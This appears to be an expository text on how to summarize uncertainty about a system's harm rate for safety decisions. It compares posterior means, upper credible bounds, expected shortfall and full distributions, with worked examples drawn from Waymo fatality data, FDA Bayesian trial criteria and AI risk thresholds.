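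The derivation also assumes that harm is equally bad under every hypothesis. In the earlier example, the dangerous hypothesis has a probability of 1% and the predictive probability of harm is 0.001. If the loss from harm is 500 under the benign hypothesis and 5,000 under the dangerous one, the expected loss is about 5. Multiplying the predictive probability by the probability-weighted average of the two losses, 545, gives only about 0.5. This is too low because almost all the harm would occur under the dangerous hypothesis, where the loss is ten times as large. The operator has to average the product of θ and L, and knowing the mean or an upper bound of θ is not enough to do this.

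What we learn later matters when a decision is expensive to reverse. According to a result that the National Academies panel cites, a builder should rely on the present mean alone if it will stay the same over the life of the project. If new research might raise the mean above a regulatory limit and force an expensive retrofit, the builder should take that possibility into account.

Some writers deny that a decision maker always has a single posterior. *Knightian Uncertainty from a Bayesian perspective* quotes John Maynard Keynes, who wrote in 1937 that there was no scientific basis for calculating the probability of events such as a European war: "We simply do not know." *Decision making with unreliable probabilities* (1983) is less drastic. It represents a person's beliefs by a set of probability distributions and adds a measure of how reliable they are, so two people with the same best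 estimate can reasonably decide differently. Anyone who accepts either position will reject the first step of the derivation, which averages over a single posterior.

### What one number leaves out

Critics most often object that the predictive probability does not show how little evidence may support it. With a uniform prior, the system with no harms in 1,000 exposures and another with 1,000 harms in a million exposures both have a predictive probability of about 0.0010. If each then causes harm on its next exposure, the first system's predictive probability doubles to about 0.0020, while the second's hardly changes. Howard's nuclear example has a similar effect, since one failure in a group of plants with a low failure probability could significantly raise the probability for another plant in the group.

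Keller and colleagues add that a predictive probability mixes chance with ignorance, so it isn't a physical property of the system. They advise analysts not to read it as the actual chance of an event, such as a flood exceeding a given level. In the two-hypothesis example, an operator who expected about one harm per thousand exposures would be wrong under either hypothesis.

Supporters of the mean reply that these differences don't affect the decision about the next exposure. Both systems have an expected loss of about 0.5, and the operator should run both. *When Is Uncertainty About Uncertainty Worth Characterizing?* argues more generally, for risk assessment in fields from terrorism to health, that describing uncertainty about probabilities often has no value of information, meaning that it can't lead to a better decision, even though official guidance urges analysts to do it. The National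 Academies panel wanted the rival models and their parameters kept in a study's documentation, where regulators and other specialists could examine them, but thought that the decision maker could mostly do without them.

Supporters can also point out that the mean may be higher when evidence is weak. With a uniform prior, ten exposures without harm give a predictive probability of 1/12, or about 0.083, and an expected loss of about 42. After 100 such exposures, the expected loss is still about 5.

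That protection comes from the uniform prior, and other priors weaken it. The earlier prior, which puts half its weight on a harm rate of zero, gives a predictive probability of 1/(n + 2)² after n clean exposures. This drops to 0.002 or less after 21 clean exposures, compared with 498 under the uniform prior. An operator who receives only the figure 0.002 can't tell whether it rests mainly on testing or on an assumption about the design. The panel's advice to leave the details to specialists therefore works only if someone has checked the prior.

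## The case for an upper credible bound

Engineers report an upper credible bound so that their safety claims are unlikely to be wrong. Regulators and buyers may rely for years on a claim such as "this system causes harm less than twice in a thousand exposures." After 1,000 clean exposures, with a uniform prior, the predictive probability of harm is 0.0010, but there is a 37% probability that the harm rate θ is higher than that. A regulator who certified 10,000 such systems as meeting a limit of 0.002 would issue about 1,350 false certificates. One who certified only systems whose 95% upper bound met the limit would expect at most 500 false certificates in 10,000, if the posteriors were right.

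### Probability of frequency

Kaplan and Garrick's *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981) supplied much of the vocabulary for this view. They use "frequency" for the result of repeated trials, even if the trials happen only in a thought experiment, and "probability" for a degree of belief. To put degrees of belief on a scale, they imagine a basket of coupons numbered from 1 to 1,000. They define probability 0.632 as the confidence of a person about to draw a coupon blindfolded that its number will be 632 or lower.

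They then ask for the probability that a coin will land heads on its next toss, which is a single number. They also ask what percentage of 10,000 tosses will land heads. The answer to this second question is a probability curve over the possible percentages, which they call the probability of frequency. The mean of this curve answers the first question, but the mean alone does not determine the curve. The harm rate θ is a frequency in this sense, and the posterior is a probability curve over it.

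Kaplan and Garrick distinguished probability from frequency for a practical reason. Whenever an analyst presents a risk curve, they wrote, someone asks how confident the analyst is in it. If the curve consists of probabilities, it already expresses the analyst's confidence, and the question seems to have no answer. If it consists of frequencies, the analyst can answer with an upper credible bound, such as 90% confidence that accidents above a certain size happen no more than once in 10,000 years. Kaplan and Garrick recommended showing curves for many confidence levels rather than reporting one bound alone.

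In *Formalisms for Handling Phenomenological Uncertainties*, Kaplan (1993) returned to these concepts after a study of whether the liner of one type of reactor containment would fail in a core melt. The frequency of such a failure exists only in a thought experiment, because measuring it would require melting a series of reactor cores.

### Confidence in software

Software engineers often state a reliability claim together with a confidence level. In 1993, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued that no feasible amount of testing could show that critical aircraft software fails less than once in a billion hours (about 114,000 years), as required. With a flat prior on the failure rate, the posterior mean would reach this target after a billion hours without failure, and the 99% upper bound after 4.6 billion. Neither amount of testing is feasible, so the choice between the mean and the upper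 bound makes no practical difference here.

The choice between the predictive probability and the upper credible bound matters for less extreme targets. Suppose a reactor's shutdown software must fail on fewer than one in 10,000 demands. With a uniform prior, the predictive probability meets the target after 9,998 demands without a failure, and the 99% upper credible bound meets it after about 46,000. An automated test program could feasibly run either number.

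False claims are also a particular concern with software, because every copy contains the same programming errors, so an assessor who is wrong about one installation is wrong about all of them.

### Who pays for the missing evidence

Supporters of the bound also argue from fairness. The developer of a system decides how much to test it and earns the revenue from it, while passengers and neighbors suffer much of the harm and have little say in the testing. If the system goes into use after little testing, injuries to these people reveal whether its harm rate is high. Supporters conclude that the developer should bear the burden of uncertainty about the rate, since only the developer can easily learn more about it.

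A system with 1,000 harms in a million exposures has almost the same predictive probability of harm as one with no harms in a thousand. But the first system's 95% upper credible bound is only about 0.00105, so it meets a limit of 0.002. The less tested system needs 496 more exposures without harm to meet that limit.

As with the mean, this protection works only if someone other than the developer sets or checks the prior.

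### Why understating must cost 19 times as much

The 95% bound is the best single report of θ for an assessor who pays 19 times as much for understating it as for overstating it by the same amount. To see why, let the assessor report a value r and pay 19 × (θ − r) if θ turns out higher than r, or r − θ if it turns out lower. Raising r by a tiny amount ε saves 19ε when θ is above r and costs ε when θ is below it. The assessor should therefore keep raising r as long as

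19 × P(θ > r) > P(θ ≤ r).

The two sides are equal when P(θ ≤ r) = 19/20, so the best r is the 95% upper credible bound. By the same argument, the 99.9% bound is best when understating is 999 times as bad as overstating, and the median is best when the two errors are equally bad.

With the posterior from 1,000 harm-free exposures, an assessor can expect a penalty of about 0.0074 for reporting the mean of 0.0010 and about 0.0030 for reporting the upper bound of 0.0030. The mean is at the 63rd percentile of this posterior, so under penalties of this type it would be the best report only if understating the rate were penalized about 1.7 times as heavily as overstating it.

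Some real costs have roughly this form. A company might set aside money to compensate people its product will harm. Any excess sits idle, while a shortfall may force the company into expensive borrowing or bankruptcy. If a unit of shortfall costs 19 times as much as an idle unit, and the product has so many exposures that total harm is nearly proportional to θ, the company should set aside enough to cover the harm expected if θ equals its 95% upper credible bound.

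For a decision to run or refuse a system for one exposure, the expected-loss argument for the mean still applies. Most people who use a 95% level adopt it by statistical convention and haven't derived it from a ratio of losses. An assessor who keeps that level accepts a ratio of 19 to 1, whether or not that ratio fits the case.

### Aversion to unknown probabilities

A person may also prefer a known harm rate to an unknown one with the same mean, which economists call ambiguity aversion. Daniel Ellsberg described the standard example in 1961. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 balls that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black for the same prize. Many would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", because they know that 60 of the 90 balls will win.

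Making both choices violates Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, an axiom of expected-utility theory. Within each pair, both bets have the same result if the ball is yellow, so yellow should not affect the choice between them. A person who chooses red over black because red seems more probable should therefore also choose "red or yellow" over "black or yellow". No single set of probabilities for the three colors fits both choices.

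Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin defended such preferences in 1982 with the example of Miss Julie, who can bet on three tennis matches. In the first, she knows both players well and expects an even match. In the second, she knows nothing about the players. In the third, she has heard that one player is far better than the other, but not which one. She gives each player a probability of one half of winning in all three matches, but Gärdenfors and Sahlin thought it rational for her to bet only on the first.

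Under their decision rule, a person considers every probability distribution that the evidence makes reliable enough and picks the option whose lowest expected utility across those distributions is highest. Suppose an operator gains 1 from each exposure and loses 500 from each harm, and counts every harm rate up to the 95% bound of 0.0030 as reliable enough. The lowest expected gain from running the system is 1 − 500 × 0.0030 = −0.5 per exposure. Refusing gives 0, so the operator refuses. For a choice like this one, the rule amounts to comparing the upper bound with the break-even rate.

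Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed a more gradual model in 2005. The decision maker calculates the expected gain for each possible θ, passes it through a function φ, and then averages over the posterior:

V = ∫ φ(B − Lθ) p(θ | D) dθ,

where B is the benefit of one exposure and L the loss from one harm. If φ is a straight line, only the mean of θ affects the choice. If φ is concave, so that it falls steeply for losses and rises slowly for gains, the harm rates at which the operator does badly get extra weight.

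A common choice is φ(x) = −exp(−αx), where a larger α means more aversion. As α approaches zero, the operator values running the system the same as a certain gain of 0.50, which is its expected value. At α = 1 the equivalent gain is about 0.31, and above roughly α = 1.6 the operator refuses to run the system.

Defenders of expected utility reply that ambiguity aversion can make people act against their own plans. Suppose someone chooses "black or yellow" over "red or yellow", then learns only whether the drawn ball is yellow. If it is, both bets win. If it isn't, the choice is between red and black, and the person prefers red. Either way, the person likes the rejected bet at least as much as the chosen one, and might pay to swap. An operator with such preferences might reverse a safety decision after news that should not have changed it.

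Ellsberg answered that some people, including some who knew the axioms well, kept their choices after he pointed out the conflict. He took this as a reason to doubt that the axioms describe all reasonable behavior.

### Driverless cars and 271 million miles

Driverless cars are a good test of the predictive probability and the upper credible bound because the death rate of human drivers is an obvious limit. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation asked how far such cars would have to drive without a death to show that they match the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

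With a flat prior on the death rate θ and no deaths in m miles, the posterior density is m × exp(−mθ). Its mean is 1/m and its 95% upper bound is ln(20)/m, or about 3/m. The mean falls to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles after about 92 million miles, and the bound falls to that rate after about 275 million. Kalra and Paddock calculated the 275 million figure using a classical confidence bound, and estimated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover the distance.

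Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, has nearly covered that distance. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. But the assumption of no deaths has failed. Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, counted two fatal crashes and noted that Waymo was not directly responsible for either.

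The first was a collision in San Francisco in January 2025 that involved an empty Waymo and at least five other vehicles. NBC Bay Area described it as the first fatal crash involving a driverless car. Later that year in Arizona, a motorcyclist hit a Waymo, landed in the road and was fatally injured. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) reports a third death, in Dallas in August 2026. According to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026), another car struck the man first and threw him against the Waymo. That crash happened after June and outside the five areas, so it should not be counted against the 271.3 million miles.

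With k deaths in m miles and a flat prior, the posterior for the death rate is a gamma distribution with mean (k + 1)/m. For human drivers, Zipper gives about one death per 80 million miles, or 1.25 per 100 million. The table shows deaths per 100 million miles for Waymo's record at two dates, and for the later record excluding crashes in which Waymo appeared not to be at fault.

| Record | Mean | 95% upper credible bound |
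|---|---|---|
| 2 deaths in 127 million miles (Zipper's count, January 2026) | 2.4 | 5.0 |
| 2 deaths in 271.3 million miles (to June 2026) | 1.11 | 2.32 |
| 0 deaths in 271.3 million miles (no crashes with Waymo at fault) | 0.37 | 1.10 |

In January, Waymo's cars failed the comparison with human drivers on both the mean and the upper bound. With data through June, they pass on the mean but still fail on the bound, and the probability that their death rate is higher than 1.25 is about 34%. If there were no more deaths, the bound would drop to 1.25 at about 504 million miles.

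The mean passes, but a small change could make it fail. At 1.11, it would narrowly fail against the benchmark of 1.09 that Kalra and Paddock used. One more death would raise the number of miles needed to pass from 240 million to 320 million. The flat prior adds the equivalent of one death to the record, and without it the rate would be 0.74. If press reports have missed a death, both numbers in the table's second row are too low.

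The limit of 1.25 also isn't directly comparable with Waymo's rate, because it counts each death once, however many vehicles were involved, while Waymo's two deaths come from crashes that involved one of its cars. Waymo warns against this mismatch and says that police-reported crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average. If that were also true of fatal crashes, the comparable human rate would be about 2.25. Waymo's mean would be half of that, and its bound of 2.32 would still be slightly above it.

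If analysts count only crashes in which Waymo was at fault, the human rate should also leave out deaths that no driver caused, which makes it somewhat lower than 1.25. Waymo's bound of 1.10 might or might not fall below that adjusted rate. The two rates also cover different roads. Henry Liu, an engineer at the University of Michigan, told Zipper that Waymo had mostly driven on streets with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or less, while the national rate includes much faster roads.

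Software updates cause a different problem. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor of engineering at Carnegie Mellon University, said in the same article that companies should "reset the odometer" after a major update. If analysts counted only the current software's miles, and it had driven 50 million without a death, the mean would be 2.0 deaths per 100 million miles and the bound would be 6.0. Koopman estimated that a clear comparison with human drivers would take about 2 billion miles. Waymo's director of safety research, Trent Victor, agreed that the mileage was still too small to draw statistical conclusions about fatal crashes alone.

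For more frequent harms, the choice between the posterior mean and the upper credible bound no longer matters. Waymo reports about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, 95% fewer than the roughly 58 that human drivers would have had over the same distance. The posterior mean is about 0.015 such crashes per million miles, and the 95% upper bound is about 0.029. Even the upper bound is only about one-seventh of the limit, which is the human rate of 0.21.

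This comparison has its own weaknesses. Zipper objects that it combines deaths with serious injuries, for which data are more likely to be missing, and Waymo leaves a crash's severity as "unknown" if it can't get the police report in time. Reports are also missing for human drivers. IIHS, an American road-safety institute funded by insurers, says in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* that about a third of injury crashes go unreported.

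A regulator who applied the 95% bound to deaths would not allow Waymo's cars on the road until they had driven at least another 230 million miles or so, but they could not drive those miles while banned. Meanwhile, people would travel with human drivers instead. If we take the posterior mean as Waymo's rate and the limit of 1.25 as the human rate, there would be about 0.14 extra deaths per 100 million miles. The argument that the public should not bear the assessor's ignorance is therefore weaker when the alternative also kills people. Some commentators, whom Zipper criticizes, go much further and treat any rule that slows robotaxis as a cause of deaths. The fatality record is too short to support that claim.

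### The average of the worst 5%

The bound's main weakness is that it doesn't depend on how far above it the harm rate might be. In the two-hypothesis example, the bound is one in a billion even though there is a 1% probability that θ is 0.1.

Suppose a harm rate has a 1% probability of being 0.1 and is otherwise one in a billion, and an assessor is penalized 19 times as heavily for understating it as for overstating it by the same amount. Reporting one in a billion has an expected penalty of about 19 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.019, while reporting 0.1 has an expected penalty of about 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.099. The low report is better unless understating is penalized more than 99 times as heavily as overstating. A credibility level above 99% would raise the bound to 0.1, but the bound could still miss high rates that are less probable.

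Klibanoff and colleagues' model of ambiguity aversion does not have this weakness. The operator in the earlier calculation would refuse to run the two-hypothesis system even with α as low as 0.1. The model supports caution about unknown rates, but not the use of a quantile to express it.

One repair is to report the average of θ over the worst 5% of the posterior. In the example, the worst 5% consists of the dangerous hypothesis, with a probability of 1%, and 4% of benign cases:

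(0.01 × 0.1 + 0.04 × 0.000000001) / 0.05 ≈ 0.02.

That is ten times the limit of 0.002, so the system fails. If the dangerous hypothesis had a probability of 2%, the average would be 0.04, and at 4% it would be 0.08. The average rises steadily with the evidence for danger, whereas the 95% bound jumps suddenly.

In finance this average is called expected shortfall or conditional value at risk. Banking regulators on the Basel Committee adopted it in their 2016 rules for trading losses, replacing a 99% quantile with the average of the worst 2.5%. Under the 19-to-1 rule, the average of the worst 5% equals the mean plus the assessor's expected penalty for the best possible report. This average is never lower than the mean or the 95% bound.

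Replacing the 95% bound with the average of the worst 5% changes little for a smooth posterior. After 1,000 exposures without harm, the average is 0.0040 and the bound is 0.0030. For Waymo's two deaths in 271.3 million miles, the average is 2.8 deaths per 100 million miles and the bound is 2.32. The change is large for a wide lognormal distribution. If the median is one accident per million years and the error factor is 1,000, the bound is 1,000 accidents per million years and the average is about 134,000.

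In the two-hypothesis example, the average is 20 times the mean, so comparing it with a limit of 0.002 is the same as comparing the mean with a limit of 0.0001. A decision analyst could get the same verdict by multiplying L, the loss from harm, by 20.

But no single value of L would reproduce the verdicts for every system. The average is 20 times the mean for the two-hypothesis system, four times the mean after 1,000 clean exposures, and 1.07 times the mean after 1,000 harms in a million exposures. The average is stricter where less is known about the rate, as supporters of the bound want, and it also responds to rare catastrophes.

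A drawback of averaging the worst 5% of the posterior is that the result depends on the part with the least evidence behind it. Suppose an assessor is 99% confident that shutdown software fails on fewer than one in 10,000 demands, but has no view about the remaining 1%. The 95% upper bound is then below 0.0001 whatever the failure rate is in that 1%, but the average of the worst 5% could be as high as 0.2 if the software always fails there.

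## The case for keeping the whole distribution

Bayes' theorem uses new evidence to reweight every possible value of the harm rate θ, so an analyst who has kept only the predictive probability (the posterior mean) or only the 95% upper credible bound cannot update it. Some risk analysts therefore want studies to report the whole posterior, so that people making later decisions can take whatever they need from it.

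### Two systems with the same predictive probability

Suppose an operator has two systems. System A has a known harm rate of 0.001. System B is the two-hypothesis system, whose rate is one in a billion with 99% probability and 0.1 with 1% probability. Both have a predictive probability of 0.001, so the operator has no reason to prefer either for a single exposure.

The operator then runs each system for 100 exposures, and neither causes harm. System A's predictive probability stays at 0.001, because the operator already knew its rate. For system B, a clean record had a probability of 0.9^100, or about 0.000027, under the dangerous hypothesis and almost 1 under the benign one. The probability of the dangerous hypothesis falls from 1% to about 0.00000027, and the predictive probability becomes

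0.00000027 × 0.1 + 0.000000001 ≈ 0.00000003,

or about 3 in 100 million.

The risk in learning this is a 1% chance that B proves to be the dangerous system, in which case 100 exposures will almost certainly cause harm. System A has a 9.5% chance of causing at least one harm over the same number of exposures, and the operator learns nothing from its trial.

This difference can reverse a decision. If each exposure brings a benefit of 1 and each harm a loss of 2,000, the expected loss from harm is 2 per exposure for both systems, and an operator who needs only one exposure should refuse both. An operator who wants 10,000 exposures and will stop at the first harm should refuse A but run B. The operator would lose an average of 1 per exposure with A for as long as it runs. With B, the operator gains almost 10,000 if the system is benign. If it is dangerous, it runs for about ten exposures before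 causing harm, for a net loss of about 1,990. Weighting these outcomes by their probabilities, 99% and 1%, gives an expected gain of about 9,880. The same decision holds for any plan of at least 17 exposures.

The result depends on being able to stop after one harm and on how bad that harm is. If the loss from a single harm exceeds about 990,000, the operator should refuse B too, unless there is a safer place to test it, such as a simulator that reproduces the conditions of use.

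Neither the mean nor the 95% bound shows that B is worth testing. B has the same mean as A, and its 95% bound is one in a billion both before and after the trial. Reporting both numbers doesn't solve the problem either. A system C could have a 0.1% probability of being a version that causes harm on every exposure, and otherwise have a harm rate of one in a billion. It would have the same mean and 95% bound as B. One clean exposure would rule out the dangerous version of C, but would lower B's predictive probability of harm only from 0.0010 to 0.0009.

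### Six levels of analysis

A full distribution takes more work to produce than a single number. Paté-Cornell (1996), in *Uncertainties in risk analysis*, described six levels at which analysts treat uncertainty, numbered 0 to 5. The table gives the result at each level and the main things an analyst needs to produce it.

| Level | Result | What the analyst needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A list of hazards and of ways the system can fail | Knowledge of the design |
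| 1 | The worst possible loss | A model of the consequences |
| 2 | A plausible upper bound, such as the largest flood that engineers consider credible | A judgment about what is plausible |
| 3 | A best estimate | A preferred model with typical inputs |
| 4 | One risk curve, giving the probability of exceeding each size of loss | Probabilities for events, inputs and rival models |
| 5 | A family of risk curves that shows how far the analyst's ignorance could move the result | The same probabilities, with ignorance kept separate from chance |

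Level 0 can be enough when removing a hazard is cheap. Level 1 is of little use for comparing harm rates, since the worst possible rate is 1 for any system that might always fail. A level 2 bound looks like an upper credible bound but has no credibility level. For example, an analyst may set three independent inputs at their 95th percentiles to be cautious. The probability that all three are at least that bad is only 1 in 8,000, and someone who sees just the final figure can't tell how cautious it is.

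A level 4 analysis of system B gives its predictive probability of harm, 0.001. Only a level 5 analysis gives the two possible rates and their weights, which the operator needed to see that a trial was worthwhile. Level 5 also takes the most work, as with the seismic logic trees that have thousands of branches, so Paté-Cornell asked when a full analysis is justified.

The National Academies panel on earthquake hazard thought that whether the full distribution is needed depends on the stage of the work. Experts comparing rival models need to see every source of uncertainty. Someone deciding which research to fund usually needs only a few sensitivity calculations, and a detailed analysis seldom exists at that stage. For the final decision, the panel preferred means, partly because estimating a mean takes less information than estimating a complete distribution. It noted that an analyst who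 uses only the best-estimate models often gets a hazard close to the mean over many models.

Using only the mean works when the distribution is narrow. When the distribution is very wide, nearly all of the mean comes from the tail, so the analyst has to study the tail anyway.

### When the mean may move

A builder can rely on the current mean alone only if that mean will not change during the project. The National Academies panel took this rule from a 1995 study by Daniele Veneziano.

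The panel's example is retrofitting. Suppose a builder is choosing between a standard design and a stronger one that costs $10 million more and halves the annual frequency of failure. The regulatory limit is one failure in 10,000 years, and the standard design has a mean frequency of 0.8 in 10,000 years. If a failure would cost $1 billion, the stronger design saves about $2 million in expected losses over 50 years. As long as the mean stays at 0.8, the builder should choose the standard design.

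Suppose a new study of the local faults is due, and the builder thinks it equally likely to raise the mean to 1.2 or lower it to 0.4. These must average to the current mean of 0.8, because a builder who expected the study to raise the mean overall should have raised it already. At 1.2, the standard building would break the limit and need a $50 million retrofit. The expected cost of retrofitting is $25 million, so the builder should spend the extra $10 million now on the stronger building, which would have a mean of 0.6 or 0.2 and meet the limit either way. If the study could move the mean only to 0.7 or 0.9, the standard design would again be the better choice.

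The fluctuations matter here because a rise in the mean can cause a large loss, while a fall brings only a modest gain. The builder can't recover money already spent on unneeded strength.

A system that passes a safety limit on its mean can exceed that limit after more exposures. After 1,000 clean exposures, with a uniform prior, the predictive probability of harm is 0.0010, below a limit of 0.002. If the operator runs another 1,000 exposures, four or more harms would push the mean above the limit, which has a probability of about 6% under the current posterior. An operator about to build a business on the system would want to know that. A system with 1,000 harms in a million exposures has almost the same mean, but another 1,000 exposures could not push it over the limit even if every one caused harm.

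According to the panel, whether a hazard's mean will fluctuate depends on how much uncertainty new evidence might remove during the project, not on the total uncertainty. For example, an analyst may be very unsure how often large earthquakes strike a quiet region, but if no study in the next 50 years could reduce that uncertainty, the builder can rely on the mean.

To calculate the fluctuations properly, an analyst would have to predict what future research will find. The panel considered this too demanding to recommend, even for critical facilities. Instead, it suggested giving the decision maker each expert's mean hazard, to show how the decision would change if a different expert made it. Because these are means, they avoid the panel's objection that fractiles depend on a somewhat arbitrary choice of model. The panel admitted that this substitute isn't entirely satisfactory, because it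 assumes that one of today's experts will turn out to be right, when new evidence may prove them all wrong.

### Limits that use more of the distribution

A regulator can also write the limit itself to use more of the distribution, for example by capping P(θ > 0.002), the probability that the harm rate exceeds 0.002, at 5%. This is equivalent to requiring the 95% upper credible bound to be at most 0.002, since both conditions hold when at least 95% of the posterior lies at or below 0.002.

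The two rules are equivalent, but the figures reported under them are not equally useful. After 1,000 clean exposures, the bound is 0.0030 and the probability of exceeding the limit is about 13%. A regulator who would accept a 15% risk of certifying a bad system can decide from the 13% alone, but if given the bound would need the rest of the posterior as well.

In their US Army report, Atzinger and Brooks give the example of a missile that must hit its target at least 70% of the time. It has succeeded in 6 of 10 early tests and 15 of 20 later ones. Treating the early tests as the prior gives a posterior with a mean of 0.7, so a decision maker who sees only the mean learns that the missile just meets the requirement. The full posterior shows that the probability of meeting it is only about 0.52. Atzinger and Brooks read this probability off a graph as about 0.48, which is actually the probability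 of falling short, but either figure is close to even. The same posterior gives a probability of at least 0.99 that the success rate is above 0.4, which they thought could help the Army set a more realistic requirement.

They also used the posterior as an input to a larger calculation. The probability that one shot destroys its target is the product of four quantities: the reliability of the ground equipment, the reliability of the missile, the chance that the fuze works, and the chance of a kill if it does. To find the uncertainty in the product, a simulation draws values for the missile's reliability from the posterior, which it couldn't do with only a mean or a bound.

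A regulator can also limit both the mean and a bound, for example by requiring a predictive probability of at most 0.002 and a 99.9% upper credible bound of at most 0.01.

| System | Predictive probability | 99.9% bound | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known rate of 0.001 (system A) | 0.001 | 0.001 | Passes |
| 1,000 clean exposures, uniform prior | 0.0010 | 0.0069 | Passes |
| Known rate of 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 | Fails on the mean |
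| Two hypotheses (system B) | 0.001 | 0.1 | Fails on the bound |
| System B after 22 clean exposures | 0.0001 | One in a billion | Passes |

The rule rejects both a system known to be too harmful and one that might be very harmful, and it lets B qualify after a short trial with about a 0.9% chance of causing harm. The rule also keeps the bound's sudden jump, since B fails until it has had 22 exposures without harm. System C would pass without a trial, because its dangerous version has a probability of exactly 0.1%.

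Drug developers have a similar rule. In 2018, Satrajit Roychoudhury and colleagues proposed that a mid-stage trial should count as a success only if it gives strong evidence of an effect and the estimated effect is large enough to matter to patients.

### Success criteria in drug trials

Drug regulation shows how an exceedance criterion works when large sums depend on it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States. In FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guide for those companies, the usual criterion for a successful Bayesian trial has the form

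Pr(d > a) > c,

where d is the size of the drug's effect, a is the smallest effect that counts as beneficial, and c is the probability that the company has to reach. The criterion limits the probability that the drug falls short to less than 1 − c.

The guide describes three approaches to choosing a and c. The company can choose them so that a drug with no benefit would succeed in at most 2.5% of trials, the usual standard in classical statistics. If the prior accurately summarizes what people knew before the trial, the company and FDA can decide directly whether a chance of 1 − c that the drug doesn't work is small enough for the disease. They can also assign losses to approving an ineffective drug and to rejecting an effective one, and choose the criterion with the lowest expected loss. With fixed losses, a c of 0.975 is right when a wrong approval is 39 times as bad as a wrong rejection,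 since 39/40 = 0.975.

These approaches can lead to opposite conclusions from the same posterior. *On the Calibration of Bayesian Success Criteria and Operating Characteristics* (Yang, Wang and Yuan, 2026) reanalyzes a trial of 706 patients who had suffered a heart attack with cardiogenic shock, in which the heart can't pump enough blood. Doctors opened either only the artery that had caused the attack or all seriously blocked arteries at once. Within a year, 50.0% of the patients in the single-artery group had died or needed treatment for kidney failure, compared with 56.9% in the other group. Flat priors gave a probability of 0.965 that the single-artery treatment was better.

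The trial failed at the classical threshold of 0.975. Yang and colleagues then set the threshold c so that only 2.5% of the trials declared successful would involve an ineffective treatment. This required a second prior for how the treatments really perform, which they based on earlier patient records. The threshold fell to 0.772, and the trial succeeded. Under a stricter target of 1%, the threshold was 0.909 and the trial still succeeded. With a pessimistic prior and the 1% target, the threshold was 0.983 and the trial failed.

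A doctor who learns only that the trial failed can't recover the posterior probability of 0.965. With that number, the doctor could work out that the treatment is worth adopting unless wrongly adopting it would be more than about 28 times as bad as wrongly rejecting it. This is a strong argument for publishing the posterior along with the verdict.

The lower thresholds deserve some suspicion, however. Yang and colleagues set them years after the trial's results were reported, and their main prior came from 161 earlier patients whose results already favored the single-artery treatment. At a threshold of 0.772, a trial of two equally good treatments would end in "success" about 22% of the time. But with stricter thresholds, the treatment works in a larger share of the failed trials, rising from 36% to 45% when the target falls from 2.5% to 1%.

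The paper also shows how much any such guarantee depends on the prior. If the analysis uses the right prior, at most a fraction 1 − c of successful trials will involve an ineffective treatment. Otherwise, provided the prior is wrong only about how common effective treatments are, the maximum is

1 / (R × c/(1 − c) + 1),

where R is the true prior odds that a treatment works divided by the odds assumed in the analysis. Suppose the analysis assumes even odds in a field where only one treatment in ten works. Then R is 1/9, and with c at 0.975, up to 19% of the successes could be false instead of 2.5%. A regulator who certifies systems because their harm rate is "95% certain" to be below a limit faces the same problem if most systems are worse than the prior assumed.

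### Numerical limits for AI

A numerical limit is incomplete until whoever sets it specifies which summary of the distribution has to meet it. The US nuclear regulator specifies the mean. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, 2024) discusses such limits for the most capable AI systems. Its example is a rule that the likelihood of cybercriminals using an AI system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points.

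To apply this wording, a developer who is unsure how far the system would raise that likelihood has to choose which figure to compare with the limit, such as the mean increase or an upper credible bound. If the developer gives 90% probability to no increase and 10% to an increase of 5 percentage points, the mean increase is 0.5 points and the 95% bound is 5 points. With a limit of 1 point, the developer could deploy the system if the limit applies to the mean, but not if it applies to the 95% bound. Because AI risk is hard to estimate reliably, Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies for now rely mainly on capability thresholds, which are limits on what a system can do, and use risk thresholds to help set them.

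The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to add a safety margin to their criteria for acceptable risk, to allow for uncertainty in their assessments. Like an upper bound, a margin makes a limit stricter, but developers can apply it to either a mean or a quantile.

### Who sets the threshold

Critics of reporting the whole distribution object that it is hard to state and that it leaves the real decision to someone else.

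Some distributions are easy to report. The posterior after 1,000 clean exposures is Beta(1, 1001), so the name of a standard distribution and two numbers describe it completely. Two rates and one weight describe System B's distribution. A seismic study with thousands of weighted curves is much harder to summarize, but its authors can publish the curves for specialists and give the decision maker the mean and the probabilities of exceeding a few important rates. This summary loses some information, as the comparison of systems B and C shows, but anyone who needs to update the result can use the curves.

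The objection about the threshold is more serious. Atzinger and Brooks quote the engineer Alvin Drake, who wrote in 1966 that analysts should help to use all the evidence consistently and not leave the job "to some mysterious decision maker a few echelons up." Drake was criticizing analysts who ignore part of the evidence, but his complaint also fits an analyst who hands over a posterior with no advice on how to use it. An official without statistical training may then pick whichever summary is easiest to defend.

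Witold (2026), in *fda guidance on bayesian clinical trials*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, welcomed the option in FDA's draft guidance of basing success criteria on expected losses. But he noted that the draft covers this option in one very general paragraph, and he found it hard to imagine a company confidently designing a trial from that. A commenter added that the company and FDA would have to agree on both the prior and the losses, and that FDA would need to treat companies consistently even as its reviewers change.

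Reporting one number still involves these choices. An analyst who reports a 95% bound has chosen the 95%, and one who compares a mean with a limit relies on whoever set the limit to have weighed the losses. Reporting the distribution leaves the choice to people with more authority to make it. Koessler and colleagues, for example, consider regulators the most legitimate body to set risk thresholds for AI.

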